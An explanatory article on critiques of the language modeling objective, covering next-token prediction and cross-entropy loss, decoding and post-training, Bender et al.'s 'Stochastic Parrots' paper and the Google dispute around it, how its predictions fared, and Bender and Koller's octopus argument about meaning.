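# Critiques of the language modeling objective: Bender et al. (2021), later objections, and the alignment account

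## What a language model is trained to do

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers first train such a model to predict text. The model reads part of a document and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, and training raises the probability of the token that follows in the document. This training goal is called the language modeling objective, or next-token prediction.

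Some critics think the objective itself is at fault. They argue that predicting text gives a system no access to the text's meaning, that it rewards plausible falsehood, that it teaches planning badly, or that it passes on the bad motives of human writers. The best-known criticism comes from Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Others think models fail because the objective differs from what designers and users want, and that further training can narrow the gap. Judging these positions requires some knowledge of what the objective rewards and how much of a current model's training still follows it.

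### Predicting strings

Bender and colleagues define language models as systems "trained on string prediction tasks", where a string is any sequence of characters or words. The model may predict a missing token from only the text before it or from the text on both sides. This definition covers both GPT-3 and the n-gram models of earlier decades, which counted how often short runs of words occurred.

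Bender et al. (2021) credit the idea of language modeling to the mathematician Claude Shannon. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Shannon treated English as the output of a random process that picks each symbol with probabilities that depend on the symbols before it. He then built samples by hand. Letters drawn with equal probability produced gibberish, but words drawn according to how often each follows the previous one produced passages such as "attack on an English writer that the character of this", which he considered "not at all unreasonable".

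Shannon deliberately set aside the meaning of messages as "irrelevant to the engineering problem", because a telegraph line has to carry whatever anyone sends. This was sensible for a theory of telegraph lines, but much of the critics' dispute is about whether ignoring meaning is still harmless in a system that answers questions.

### The chain rule and the loss

A model that predicts one token at a time also gives a probability to whole texts, by the chain rule of probability:

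P(w₁, w₂, …, w_T) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(w_T | w₁, …, w_T₋₁)

The probability of a text is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, counts roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of a hundred tokens, far too many to list, but a model can score any one of them with a hundred predictions in a row. The rule is also exact. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) point out in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that a good enough next-token predictor can, in principle, represent any distribution over texts.

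Training needs a measure of how bad the predictions are. The usual one is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log P(w_t | w₁, …, w_t₋₁)

The training loss is the average, over all positions, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a token's loss is 0 nats if the model gave it a probability of 100%, 0.69 at 50%, and 4.61 at 1%. Confident mistakes therefore increase the loss sharply. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal et al., 2024) derives the same loss from the more general aim of bringing the model's distribution over texts as close as possible to the distribution that produced the training data.

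Now suppose that in some corpus the words "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra" 60% of the time and with "Sydney" 40% of the time. The capital is Canberra. A model that matches the corpus pays 0.51 nats whenever "Canberra" comes up and 0.92 whenever "Sydney" does:

0.6 × 0.51 + 0.4 × 0.92 ≈ 0.67 nats

A second model gives "Canberra" 99% and "Sydney" 1%. It pays almost nothing when the text is right, but 4.61 nats when the text is wrong:

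0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 4.61 ≈ 1.85 nats

So the model that is more accurate about geography has nearly three times the loss. If the percentages in the corpus were swapped, the model with the lowest loss would prefer "Sydney". A model lowers its loss by matching the text, so training favors true answers only where the text is true.

If nothing earlier in the document helps distinguish the two cases, no model can get below 0.67 nats on this phrase. This minimum is the entropy of the text, the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect predictor. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon estimated the entropy of ordinary literary English at roughly one bit per letter, or about 0.69 nats.

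The 60% is the probability that this token comes next, as Aboulalaâ stresses, but it is easy to misread as a degree of belief that the resulting statement is true. A forecaster is calibrated if the things given a 60% chance happen 60% of the time. The cross-entropy loss pushes a model towards calibration about the next token, but no term in the loss refers to whether the statement is true.

Real training is more complicated than the example in two ways. A model conditions on everything earlier in the document, so if the mistake is common in forum posts and rare in encyclopedias, the model can learn to give "Canberra" a higher probability after encyclopedic prose. A model also has to fit millions of other sentences with the same parameters, which can bias it towards answers that follow a pattern. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested the second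 effect on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. The paper compared the probability of the right answer with that of all the wrong answers its error generator could have produced, so a model that only matched frequencies would score exactly 50%.

When the errors were random, his model with 86 million parameters assigned 59% of the probability to the right answer. Smaller models showed no preference for it. When a single false rule produced all the errors for a given type of problem, the preference was missing at every size, although the right answer stayed slightly ahead with one false rule that was constructed differently. Two experiments by Krestnikov failed to confirm a possible explanation, that a model has to memorize random errors one by one but can learn a consistent rule, true or false, more easily. The 86-million-parameter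 model is about two thousand times smaller than GPT-3, so the 59% is a poor guide to the size of the effect in a modern system. Still, the result slightly qualifies the Canberra example, because it shows that training on text can favor truth over scattered mistakes, though it gives much less protection against a mistake that many people make in the same way.

### Training on the right text, generating from its own

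During training, the model always receives the correct earlier tokens, even if it predicted different ones. This method is called teacher forcing. Shannon's 1951 experiment did the same with a person, who guessed a passage letter by letter and was told the right letter after each wrong guess. The person guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly. Teacher forcing makes training fast because the whole text is available from the start, so a modern network can compute its predictions for every position at once.

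When a language model generates text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, a separate procedure picks one, and the chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step. If the procedure picks "Sydney", the model predicts the rest from text that includes "The capital of Australia is Sydney", and a sentence about Parliament meeting near the Opera House becomes a reasonable continuation. In training, a 40% probability on "Sydney" would have added a fraction of a nat to the loss, and the next input would still have come from the correct text.

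Bachmann and Nagarajan complain that critics often conflate training with teacher forcing and generating text. A model might learn to predict the next token very well but make mistakes when it has to build on its own output. Or teacher forcing might fail to produce good predictions in the first place, and then no method of generation can fix the problem.

A procedure called a decoding algorithm picks the token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the 60/40 model would output "Canberra" every time. Plain sampling draws tokens according to the model's probabilities, so it would output "Sydney" 40% of the time. Setting a parameter called temperature below 1 gives results between these two by shifting probability towards the likelier tokens. At 0.6, the value that the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports using, the probability of "Canberra" would rise to about 66%.

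Greedy decoding seems the best choice here only because most of the corpus is right. It also tends to produce flat, repetitive prose. Plain sampling can pick implausible tokens. If these hold 3% of the probability at each step, as Aboulalaâ supposes, a 500-token text will almost certainly contain at least one. Most deployed systems therefore exclude the least likely tokens before sampling. According to *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs* (2025), the right algorithm depends on the user's goal, since someone looking for a correct answer needs a different one from someone who wants fresh writing.

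### The stages of training today

Few people now use a model that has only learned to predict documents. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, produces a base model, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as "generally not yet suited for specific, practical applications". Given a question, a base model may answer it or add three more questions, because both kinds of text appear in documents. Post-training is everything done after pretraining to make the model useful, safe or better at tasks.

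*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the process in unusual detail, because the researchers' employer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its data and code as well as its models. They pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Next came a shorter "midtraining" stage on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then a stage on long documents. For the larger model, these three stages took about 47 days and post-training took about nine.

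Midtraining still uses next-token prediction, and so does supervised fine-tuning, the first step of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives nearly identical formulas for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The only real difference is that fine-tuning sums the log-probabilities of just the answer's tokens, not the prompt's. The model is still imitating text, but someone has chosen that text as an example of good behavior.

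Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the objective. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard method. The fine-tuned model writes several answers to each prompt, people rank them, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings. Training then pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for diverging too far from the original fine-tuned model. Many developers, including the Olmo team, use direct preference optimization, a related method that requires less compute because it learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model.

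Because of the penalty, the new probabilities still depend on the old ones. In the ideal case, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If "Canberra" scores one point more than "Sydney" and β is 0.5, the 60/40 model's probability for "Canberra" rises from 60% to about 92%. If the raters believe that the capital is Sydney and the scores are reversed, it falls to about 17%. Agreement with the raters, as estimated by a model of their preferences, has replaced agreement with the corpus as the goal of training.

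When a program can check the answer, developers can do without the raters. The model attempts a mathematics problem or coding task many times, a checker scores each attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study that retrained the earlier OLMo 2 model, lists the objective at each stage: cross-entropy for midtraining and supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization, then reinforcement learning on a checker's score. Some projects skip preference training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, usually goes straight from an instruction-following model to checkable tasks.

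This last stage has become central to the strongest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the company's models learn through reinforcement learning to work through a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives less detail about method. It says that the company pretrained the model on web pages, private datasets and text from other models, then post-trained it towards the values in a document called Claude's constitution.

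Reinforcement learning depends on earlier training because it can only strengthen attempts that the model already makes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a training recipe that greatly improved the reasoning of Qwen models but failed entirely on Llama models, whose earlier training had included much less step-by-step reasoning.

Calling a finished chatbot a "next-token predictor" is ambiguous. The chatbot still produces probabilities for the next token and writes one token at a time, but the last stages of its training rewarded it for something other than predicting the next token in a document.

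### Four targets of criticism

Arguments about next-token prediction often mix up criticisms of the objective, the data, the generation method and how people use the model. The Australian example helps to distinguish them.

A problem comes from the objective if it would remain after perfect training on an accurate corpus. A model's repetition of a common error about Australia's capital fails this test, because if editors corrected every sentence in the corpus, the same loss would favor giving "Canberra" a probability of 100%. Critics who say that text alone cannot supply meaning claim that their objection passes the test, because the corrected corpus would still contain only words.

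With the errors left in, the fault lies at least partly in the data. Much of what Bender and colleagues object to is of this kind, such as the overrepresentation of dominant viewpoints in text from the web. *PretrainRL* (2026) traces many false statements to the uneven frequency with which facts turn up in the training text. (The energy cost that Bender and colleagues also raise comes from the size of models, and would be much the same for any objective at that scale.)

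The generation method can be criticized separately because two systems with identical parameters can behave differently. Switching decoders, without any retraining, can take a model from always naming Canberra as Australia's capital to naming Sydney four times in ten.

Whether the 60/40 model is defective depends on its use. Early language models helped speech recognition systems choose between possible transcripts. For that job, a substantial probability on "Sydney" is correct because people do say it, and a system whose model nearly ruled it out would transcribe them wrongly. The same probability is a fault when someone asks the model for the capital of Australia and believes the reply. The model was trained to match the statistics of language, but the user wanted something else, which Chaudhari and colleagues call an "objective mismatch."

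## What Bender et al. (2021) argued

Bender and colleagues presented *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?* in March 2021 at a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. The paper made "stochastic parrot" a common phrase, but it is mostly about the size of language models. Google's BERT, from 2019, had 340 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Google's newest model at the time, Switch-C, had 1.57 trillion, more than 4,000 times as many. Bender and colleagues asked what burdens this growth created, who bore them, and what else researchers could have done with the effort. Their criticism of string prediction comes late in the paper and takes up only a small part of it.

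### Energy, money and who pays

Bender et al. begin with electricity use, relying on estimates that Emma Strubell and colleagues published in 2019. Training a single BERT model took about as much energy as a flight across the United States. Having a computer try out many network designs to find a good one took far more computation and emitted an estimated 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person.

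Bender et al. were also concerned about the financial cost. Strubell's team estimated that, for translation from English to German, it took an extra $150,000 of computing to gain 0.1 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches human ones. At such prices, few groups can take part in the research, and those few decide which languages get good technology.

The environmental argument is mainly about fairness. Climate change affects poor and marginalized communities first, while the benefits of language technology go mostly to people who are already well off. Bender and colleagues ask whether it is fair that people in the Maldives, or the 800,000 people in Sudan who had recently been affected by floods, should bear the environmental harm of ever larger English models when nobody was building similar ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

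The 284-tonne figure was far too high for the procedure it described. A month after the conference, David Patterson and colleagues at Google and Berkeley published *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), which put the true figure at 3.2 tonnes. Strubell's team had assumed less efficient hardware than Google used, and had not known that the search ran on small test models. But Patterson's team also estimated that training GPT-3, the kind of model the critics were worried about, had emitted 552 tonnes, nearly twice the original figure.

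### Why a huge corpus is not a representative one

Bender et al. (2021) argued that even billions of web pages do not contain everyone's point of view. They traced the text from writer to training set and pointed out who is left out along the way.

Internet users are disproportionately young and from rich countries, and some leave the large platforms because of harassment. Bender et al. cite a researcher who documented cases in which Twitter suspended people who had received death threats but left the senders' accounts up. People who feel unwelcome may start their own sites, such as blogs by older people about age discrimination. Few other pages link to these blogs, so programs that collect web text are less likely to find them.

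Developers then choose among the pages they have. OpenAI built GPT-2's training data from pages that Reddit users had linked to. In 2016, 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. On Wikipedia, another standard source, surveys found that only 8.8% to 15% of editors were women or girls. For GPT-3, OpenAI filtered a much larger web archive, Common Crawl, by training a classifier to keep pages that resembled GPT-2's training data. Google's Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, part of the training data for a trillion-parameter model, leaves out every page that contains any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them about sex. This removes pornography and some hate speech, but also pages from LGBTQ communities that use words such as "twink", including text that describes their members positively.

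From this evidence, Bender et al. conclude that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are more common in the training data than in the population. That goes somewhat beyond their evidence. The Reddit figures describe the people who chose the links, who need not resemble the people who wrote the pages, and the paper does not directly compare opinions in the corpus with opinions in the population. They have much better evidence for the weaker claim that a bigger crawl does not fix a skewed one, because every filter they describe would work the same way on ten times as much text.

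Bender and colleagues also described "value-lock", in which a model keeps the attitudes of the period its training text comes from while social movements change how people talk. As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered police shootings of Black people faster and more fully, and went back to write about earlier ones. A model trained before then would have missed the new framing. Bender and colleagues doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain often enough to keep up. Movements that the press ignores might never appear in the training data.

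The paper then cites evidence of bias in existing models. BERT associated phrases about disabled people with more negative words. Other researchers had found that GPT-2's training data included 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from forums that Reddit had banned.

Bender et al. think that testing for such biases in order to remove them is useful but can never be complete. Auditors usually rely on automated toxicity scores, and one widely used scorer gave higher toxicity ratings to sentences that merely mentioned marginalized groups. Auditors also have to decide in advance which groups to check, and most had started from the categories in American discrimination law. People also disagree about what counts as harmful, so any automated test has to favor some people's judgments over others'. Men and women, for example, differ noticeably in what they regard as sexual harassment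 online.

Bender et al. propose that developers budget for documentation from the start and collect only as much text as that budget covers. They use the term "documentation debt" for the situation where a dataset is undocumented and too large to document afterward. Without records of what is in the data, nobody can trace a harm to its source or hold anyone responsible for it.

### Benchmarks and wasted effort

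Bender et al. also objected to how researchers spend their time. BERT had set records on tests of language understanding, and about 26% of the papers they sampled from three leading conferences since 2018 cited it. In their view, much of this work was unproductive because the models were passing the tests without understanding language.

One study behind this claim, by Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao (2019), examined a test in which a model has to choose the missing premise of an argument. BERT scored 77%, close to the score of untrained people. Niven and Kao found that it was relying on cues such as the word "not", which happened to be more common in right answers. When they rebalanced the test so that the cues no longer helped, BERT's best score was 53%, barely better than guessing.

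The result discredits that test and BERT's score on it, but it cannot show that no language model understands anything. Bender and colleagues support that broader conclusion with a theoretical argument that Bender had made a year earlier with Alexander Koller. They argue that a language pairs form with meaning and the training data contain only form, so a model has no access to meaning.

### Text that nobody stands behind

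The phrase "stochastic parrot" appears in the sixth section, which is about readers as much as models. Bender et al. argue that people understand each other by working out what a speaker believes and is trying to convey. People do this with strangers' writing too, forming a rough picture of the writer and interpreting the words in light of it. They continue to do so when the text has no writer. If nobody meant anything by the text, readers supply any meaning they find in it, and "coherence is in fact in the eye of the beholder".

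Bender et al. use the example of a GPT-3 transcript from Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse's study of extremism. The prompt was a series of questions about a Russian mercenary group. GPT-3 continued in the same format and produced a detailed career for the group's leader, with dates, postings and a seat in parliament. The text seems to be written by someone who has read up on the subject.

Bender et al. (2021) argue that a language model's text has no communicative intent behind it, nor any model of the world or of the reader's state of mind, because "the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener". They therefore describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", guided by probabilities, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot".

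Consider a model that gives Canberra a 60% probability of being the next token and Sydney 40% when completing a sentence about Australia's capital. A person who writes that the capital is Sydney either believes it or wants the reader to believe it. When the model outputs the same sentence, a decoding algorithm has drawn the less likely of two tokens. Bender et al. worried that readers would mistake such output for someone's considered opinion.

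Bender et al. expected several kinds of harm. Models would repeat slurs and stereotypes, people would publish the output, and later models would train on it. Extremists could fill a message board with generated posts that seemed to come from sympathizers, making a recruit feel less alone. Larger models would also be more likely to reproduce personal information from their training data, which could cause harm even if no one misread the text.

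Bender et al. describe a 2017 case in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man over a Facebook post that said "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's automatic translation had turned it into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. The case differs from text with no author because the man had meant something, but readers of the Hebrew could not tell that his meaning had been lost. Bender et al. feared that more fluent systems would make such errors harder to notice, since readers can recognize clumsy wording as a sign that something is wrong.

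This part of the paper has had the closest scrutiny. The artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio, who is sympathetic to the paper, went through the passage line by line in October 2026. Salvaggio (2026) points out that much of the web does consist of people sharing thoughts with a listener. He defends the sentence by reading it as a claim that the data preserves the wording but not the intention behind it. He has more trouble with the claim about the reader's state of mind, because companies now use human feedback to adjust a model's answers to an imagined reader.

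The passage combines claims that need different evidence. Researchers can test whether a language model has an internal model of the world, and the absence of a listener in training does not settle the question. A system might find it easier to predict what a writer will say next if it keeps track of what the writer is talking about. Accountability is a separate matter. In a footnote, Bender and colleagues suggest distinguishing communicative intent from mere control of a model's output by asking whether the system, or the organization deploying it, is accountable for the truth of the text. But a court or legislature could make a company accountable for its chatbot's output without any change to the model's parameters.

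### What they recommended

Bender et al. (2021) recommended that researchers plan before they build. The plan would include estimating energy use and financial cost first, reporting both alongside accuracy, choosing data to suit the task, and documenting where the data came from. The paper also recommended "pre-mortems", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why, and consulting the people a system could affect, including those who would never use it.

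Bender et al. did not call for an end to language models. They noted that language models had improved speech recognition, and that better automatic captions help deaf people. If such uses turned out to require large models, Bender et al. suggested treating the models as a dual-use technology, perhaps with watermarks to make synthetic text detectable. They objected more strongly to systems that convincingly imitate people, and described work on synthetic human behavior as "a bright line in ethical AI development".

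None of these recommendations involves replacing next-token prediction with a different training objective.

### Sorting the claims

| Claim | Main target |
|---|---|
| Training uses too much energy and money, and the wrong people pay | Scale |
| Web text overrepresents dominant groups | Data |
| Models preserve outdated attitudes | Data, and the cost of retraining at scale |
| Models repeat stereotypes and abuse | Data |
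| Nobody can document the training text | Data and scale |
| Larger models leak more personal information | Scale and data |
| Benchmark records misdirect research | Use, on the premise that string prediction gives no access to meaning |
| Extremists and cheats can produce text cheaply | Use |
| Readers mistake synthetic text for someone's words | Objective and use |

Bender (2025) groups the paper's concerns in much the same way in lecture slides. She lists environmental costs, financial costs, datasets, the reproduction of oppression, and the danger that synthetic text will mislead people.

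A developer could answer most of the complaints in the table without changing the training objective. A small model trained on a carefully chosen corpus would use little energy and repeat fewer slurs, but it would still be a stochastic parrot in Bender et al.'s sense. Their objection to next-token prediction therefore depends on their claims about meaning and intent. If those claims are wrong, the case about energy, data and accountability still stands, and someone could accept all of it without thinking that next-token prediction is a bad way to train a model.

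### The dispute at Google

*Stochastic Parrots* was in the news before it was published. The earliest articles on Bender's list of press coverage date from early December 2020, three months before the conference, and are about Timnit Gebru, who led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell.

That November, Google managers had told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees from it. She asked who had reviewed the paper and what they had objected to, and wrote that she would arrange a date to leave if Google did not meet her conditions. Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately. It also objected to an email she had sent to a group of colleagues criticizing the company's treatment of women and minorities. Gebru says she did not resign and that Google fired her.

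Jeff Dean, then the head of Google AI, wrote in an email to staff that the authors had sent the paper for internal review only a day before the deadline, when Google required two weeks. He also wrote that it ignored too much relevant research, such as recent gains in energy efficiency and methods for reducing bias. Members of Gebru's team answered that Google often approved papers at a day's notice or less. More than 2,000 employees signed a letter of protest.

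Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by moving confidential documents out of its systems. According to press reports, she had used a program to search her own messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing.

The published paper lists four authors, one under the name "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". In slides for a 2022 talk, Bender also credits Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson, three more researchers at Google.

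Dean's criticism of the emissions figure had merit, as Patterson's recalculation soon showed. His complaint about neglected research fits the published version less well, since it discusses methods for shrinking models and tools for measuring their energy use. Google's stated objections concerned the sections on energy and bias, not the comparison of language models to parrots that made the paper famous.

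### How Bender reads the phrase now

The parrot passage seemed the riskiest part of the paper at the time of writing. In late 2020, language models mostly worked inside larger systems, such as speech recognition, where the information came from a person's speech or writing. In an interview published in *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), Bender recalls feeling "on thin ice" in warning about models that generate text for people to read. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and the American Dialect Society chose "stochastic parrot" as its 2023 AI-related word of the year.

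Bender has some regrets about the noun "parrot", since real parrots presumably have inner lives. She had in mind the verb "to parrot", meaning to repeat without understanding. "Stochastic" reflects the fact that models rarely repeat their sources word for word. She also dislikes the use of "stochastic parrot" as an insult. She told Costello and colleagues that "it's just a description" when applied to a language model, but she considers it dehumanizing when applied to a person. She objected on those grounds when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted that he was a stochastic parrot and so was everyone else. She told WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us* that people do reuse each other's phrases, but said they do so because the phrases mean something to them.

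She returned to the subject in 2026, in a May essay, *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, and a June interview with *IEEE Spectrum*. She maintains that the phrase describes how language models work and was never a hypothesis that later models could refute. She also says that the paper was about what people build, deploy and choose to believe, and she thinks its main omission was labor.

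The emphasis on people's actions fits the recommendations, which are all addressed to researchers and their employers. It is harder to accept that a description cannot be refuted, because "without any reference to meaning" describes how a system works, and such a description can be false, or true of one system and false of another. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) argues that the phrase fitted models that had only learned to predict text, but not today's chatbots, which have had a great deal of further training. Bender can reply that this training also consists of text and scores, so the system still never encounters meaning. Whether that reply works depends on what "meaning" is. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* blames the long quarrel on this question, because the critique holds on some interpretations and fails on others, and nobody had said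 clearly which one they were defending.

The paper's omission of labor is understandable, because in 2021 developers relied much less on people paid to write and compare answers. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* surveys American data workers who report low wages, unpaid training time and no mental health protection. These complaints are about employers, and next-token prediction did not cause them. If anything, the work exists because prediction alone did not produce a system people wanted to use.

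### How the predictions turned out

Energy use has grown much as Bender et al. feared, though efficiency has improved faster than they allowed for. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency estimated that data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and that this would more than double by 2030. The estimate covers all kinds of computing, but AI is a major cause of the growth. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text prompt to its Gemini chatbot used 0.24 watt-hours. At that rate, a billion prompts a day would use about 0.09 terawatt-hours a year, a tiny fraction of the data center total. Ordinary chat therefore explains little of the new demand. Training, video and long-running agents use far more energy per task.

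Gebru was still making the environmental argument in November 2026, when she told Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, that the data centers aren't really necessary. Critics also still ask who is harmed. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) argues that the economic costs of chatbots fall on marginalized groups. Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, argue that critics should spend less time asking whether language models work and more time asking at whose expense.

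The prediction about bias has held up well. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Minh Duc Bui and colleagues (2025) gave models sentences in seven regional dialects and in standard German. Every model they tested associated the dialect speakers with more negative traits. Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues (2025) examined eight models that had been trained to avoid prejudice. The models mostly gave unobjectionable answers to direct questions about prejudice, but indirect tests still found stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. Bender et al. had made a similar point about auditing, that a model can pass the obvious tests and still have biases nobody thought to test for.

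Developers differ in how much they document their training data. The Olmo project shows that a large corpus need not be secret, but the broad categories in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 are closer to normal practice among the leading companies. The "value-lock" argument has held up worst. Bender et al. assumed that retraining would be too expensive to do often, but large developers now release new models every few months, and chatbots can look up recent events. New training text can still carry old attitudes, however.

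Synthetic text has entered the training data, partly by accident and partly on purpose. Bender's *Media* page lists a March 2026 report by the news site Decrypt that Wikipedia had banned AI-generated text from its articles, which suggests that editors were dealing with a lot of it. Developers also deliberately train on other models' output, as Anthropic says it did for Opus 5. Bender et al. (2021) expected this loop to amplify prejudice. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found a different danger when they trained a series of models, each on text from the one before. Rare material disappeared first, and eventually the output became nonsense. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) showed that this collapse does not happen if developers keep the original human text and add the synthetic text to it. Developers do keep it, so total collapse is unlikely. The early loss of rare material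 is more relevant to the 2021 paper, because the words of people already underrepresented in web data are the ones that are rare.

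## The argument that meaning cannot be learned from text alone

The theory behind the parrot passage comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They argue that a system trained only on linguistic form, which includes any system trained only to predict strings, cannot learn meaning, however large it is and however much text it sees. They were objecting to researchers and journalists who wrote that models such as BERT "understand" language.

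### Meaning as a relation

Form, in Bender and Koller's terms, is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. People produce form for a purpose, which they call a communicative intent. A speaker may want to inform someone, get them to do something, or just be sociable. Meaning is then a relation:

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions in a language, I is the set of communicative intents, and M contains every pair (e, i) in which a speaker can use the expression e to convey the intent i. For example, one pair consists of "Open the window!" and the speaker's wish that the listener open a particular window. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e.

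Intents are always about something outside language, but it need not be physical. Bank accounts, file systems and imaginary worlds all qualify.

The conventional meaning of an expression lies between the expression and the speaker's intent, and stays the same wherever people use the expression. A listener who knows the language can work out the conventional meaning from the words, but needs to know something about the speaker and the situation to infer the intent from that meaning. Bender (2026), in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, illustrates the gap with a short conversation. A woman wondering whether to take an umbrella asks if it is raining, and the other person says yes. When she concludes that the other person thinks she should take the umbrella, the other person replies, "I didn't say that." The conventional meaning of "yes" here is only that it is raining, and the woman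 inferred the advice.

Bender and Koller claim that a learner with nothing but text can learn neither step.

### The octopus and the Java programs

Their main illustration is a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English but is very good at finding statistical patterns, and over time it learns to predict B's replies accurately. It also notices which words turn up in similar contexts. It has never seen a rope or a coconut, so it could not pick either out of a row of objects.

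One day O cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. O succeeds at first because A and B mostly exchanged small talk, which requires only friendly, coherent replies.

Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B detailed instructions, and asks how B's attempt went and what could be better. O cannot build the catapult because it does not know what the words refer to. It does know that "coconut" and "rope" occur in much the same contexts as "mango" and "nail", and that B often answered messages about those with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that reply. A may well be pleased, but only because she assumes that someone has thought about her catapult.

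Finally, a bear attacks A, who grabs some sticks and asks B how to make a weapon out of them. A useful answer requires knowing what sticks and bears are and inventing something B has never described. O cannot give one, so A would discover the deception if she survived. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar plea for help, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!"

Bender and Koller's second example is simpler because the meaning of a computer program depends much less on who wrote it or why. They define the meaning of a Java program as the function from its inputs to its outputs. In the example, a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub, with no compiler and no record of what any program does when it runs, and is then asked to run a program and give the output. Bender and Koller agree that this test is unfair and say this is their point, since anyone who knows what Java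 means can run it, but the code alone does not contain instructions for doing so. In their English version, a model trains on text and a separate set of photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping.

### The premise that carries the conclusion

The argument has three premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which concern things outside language.
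2. A language model's training data contain only expressions.
3. Expressions alone do not hold enough information for a learner to reconstruct the relation.

The definition of meaning is partly a matter of choice, and the language models of 2020 did train on text alone, so the conclusion depends mostly on the claim that text holds too little information. The absence of intents from the data does not establish this claim, because learners often infer things missing from their data. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) note in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that people can build a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement, since gravity produced the movement. Human intents produced the text on the web, so it may be possible to infer those intents from the text.

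Besides the thought experiments, Bender and Koller support the claim with research on children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Infants in English-speaking homes learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds from brief sessions with a live speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. These studies are good evidence about children, but a child watching television has far less language to learn from than a model trained on trillions of tokens. The television studies also don't fit the argument well, because television pairs speech with pictures, so the children had more than form but no one to interact with.

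Bender and Koller expected a language model's lack of meaning to show eventually in its behavior. They wrote in an appendix that simple arithmetic was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, any pure language model. Michael (2020), in *To Dissect an Octopus*, reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen got correct arithmetic from GPT-3 and, with some effort, reasonable advice about the bear. GPT-3 was a pure language model, so the prediction about arithmetic was wrong.

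Michael does not think this refutes the main argument. During the conference where the paper appeared, Bender wrote that the octopus was there "to show what is missing in O's (and thus modern LM's) input". Koller did hold that unrestricted conversation would eventually expose a learner of pure form. That claim is very hard to test, because each time the learner succeeds, a skeptic can propose a harder conversation.

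Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues (2024), in *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer*, draw the opposite conclusion from the models' success. They argue that because the models receive only sequences of symbols, whatever they can do must be learnable from how symbols are distributed, and that this is enough for "reasonably human-like language performance". Bender and Koller could accept this. They wrote that if systems trained on separate texts in two languages learned to translate accurately, this would show that translation doesn't require understanding. That reply protects their thesis from a lot of behavioral evidence, but it also makes the thesis less useful for predicting what a model will be unable to do.

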